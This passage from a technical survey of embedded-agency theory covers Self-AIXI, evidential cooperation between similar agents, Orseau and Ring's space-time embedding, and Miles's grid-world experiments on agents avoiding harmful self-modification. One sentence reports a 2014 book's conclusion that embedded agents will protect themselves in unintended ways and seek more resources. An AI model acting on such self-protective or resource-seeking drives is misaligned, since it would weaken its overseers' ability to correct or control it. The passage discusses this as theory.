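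Self-AIXI also needs a class of policies that includes its own policy, which is the grain of truth problem for a single agent. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles. Self-AIXI is still less embedded than joint AIXI because it treats its beliefs about itself and about the environment as independent, so it never takes its own actions as evidence about the world.

### Beliefs about whole universes

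*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this independence. Its agents have beliefs about *universes*. A universe specifies the agent's policy and everything around the agent, including how it and any other agents learn. The agent predicts its actions and its percepts with the same model, so learning about either can change its beliefs about the other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects), suppose the agent believes the other player will make the same choice with probability $m$. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $2m$. Defecting has an expected payoff of $m+3(1-m)=3-2m$. The agent cooperates if $m$ is above ¾, and it is certain to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The agents built on reflective oracles, which reason causally, would defect against a copy.

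Such an agent can become convinced of the similarity from experience, or start out believing it, without seeing the other's code. The paper's universal version gives simpler universes more weight, and the paper proves that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This is because similar agents can be described together in a shorter program than dissimilar ones. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. Other things being equal, universes with similar agents therefore start with more weight.

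Because these agents treat their actions as evidence about one another, Nash equilibrium no longer correctly describes where they end up. The paper defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response given its beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with the actions of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents respond to the similarities that actually exist. The main convergence theorem is that the agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is among those they consider. Reflective oracles again provide a class of universes that meets this condition and includes all computable ones.

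The word "subjective" matters because Bayesian learning corrects an agent's predictions only about what actually happens. If two agents always cooperate, neither sees what the other would do after a defection, so an exaggerated belief in their similarity can persist indefinitely. The theorem explains how such agents could sustain cooperation, but it doesn't guarantee that their reason for cooperating is correct. Since the agents reason evidentially, they may also give up harmless benefits, as in the toxoplasmosis problem.

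### Environments that can overwrite the agent

In all these theories, the agent may be uncertain about itself, but nothing in the world can change how it chooses. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in 2012 with their theory of *space-time embedded intelligence*. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), they wanted to avoid the unrealistic assumptions that AIXI has perfect memory and enormous computing power and cannot modify itself. They describe several degrees of embedding, and in the most extreme, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment.

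An agent's policy may then last for only one step. The agent acts, and the environment produces the next agent with a probability given by a function $\rho$. The result may be the same agent, an improved version, a damaged one or something that is no longer an agent. The problem is to find the initial program that would lead to the best results, counting everything its successors do. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program for a given machine, except that the environment can rewrite the program while it runs.

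*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant. It concludes that agents that are part of their environment will protect themselves in ways nobody intended if they take their own vulnerability into account, and will try to acquire more resources if they take their limited resources into account.

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the most extreme model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their doubt seems right as long as $\rho$ is unrestricted. One choice of $\rho$ preserves every agent forever, which restores the ordinary separation between agent and environment. Another erases every agent after its first action, so nothing it could have learned matters. Any useful advice to a designer must come from what we know about $\rho$, and nobody can write down $\rho$ for the real world.

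*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) uses a more structured model so that it can run on a computer. An agent consists of a set of actions, a set of sensors and a *brain*. On each turn, the brain receives a reward, the sensor readings and the list of available actions. It returns an action and the brain for the next turn. The transition function then takes the state, all the agents and their chosen actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. It can therefore add or remove agents, take away a sensor, or change a brain's learning rule.

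Sensors can read other agents as well as the state, which brings back the circularity of mutual prediction. In Miles's example, two agents have one sensor each, and each sensor returns the other's reading, so the definitions don't determine either reading. If one sensor instead returned the opposite of the other's reading, no pair of readings would be consistent. The ordinary recursion never has this problem. Miles suggests limiting the computation available to brains and sensors, but leaves this for later work.

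Miles's experiments test whether a learner can avoid harmful changes to itself. In a grid world where the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, one square contains "whisky", which permanently raises its exploration rate to 0.9. Q-learning doesn't avoid the whisky, because it calculates its estimates as if it will take the best action on every later turn, so they leave out the reward lost by acting at random. When Miles adds "java", which resets the exploration rate to 0.05, Q-learning learns to drink it and avoid the whisky. "Soap" is worse, because it erases the table of estimates, including what the agent has learned about soap.

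In Miles's own algorithm, *just-copy-it*, when the agent finds a square that would modify it, it sends a simplified copy of itself there and waits for a fixed period (1,000 steps in the pseudocode). If the copy's average reward is higher than its own was, the agent accepts the modification too. It learned to avoid soap this way. In another test, an agent sorts files on a computer that also contains three programs. One gives the agent a faster sorting method, one removes its ability to sort, and one erases its table. *Just-copy-it* ran only the first. A Q-learner that could run programs lost its ability to sort and earned no reward, while one that couldn't run them did reasonably well.

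The algorithm requires sensors that detect which squares would modify the agent, and the agent must be able to copy itself safely. The agent also makes mistakes when rewards are noisy or slow to arrive. In one run it drank the whisky because the copy had been lucky, and it consistently refused a camera that would have let it see further, because the copy couldn't learn to use the larger view within the trial period. The test would also miss a modification that did its damage after a million steps.

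The model also keeps part of the old separation between agent and environment. Agents are not part of the state, nothing can tamper with the reward channel, and an agent either has a given sensor or action or lacks it, so neither can be partly broken. An agent can't build another from smaller parts unless the transition function already has a rule for it. Miles suggests starting instead from a simple virtual machine on which each agent is a region of code, as in the 1984 game Core War, where two programs share one memory and each tries to take control of the other.
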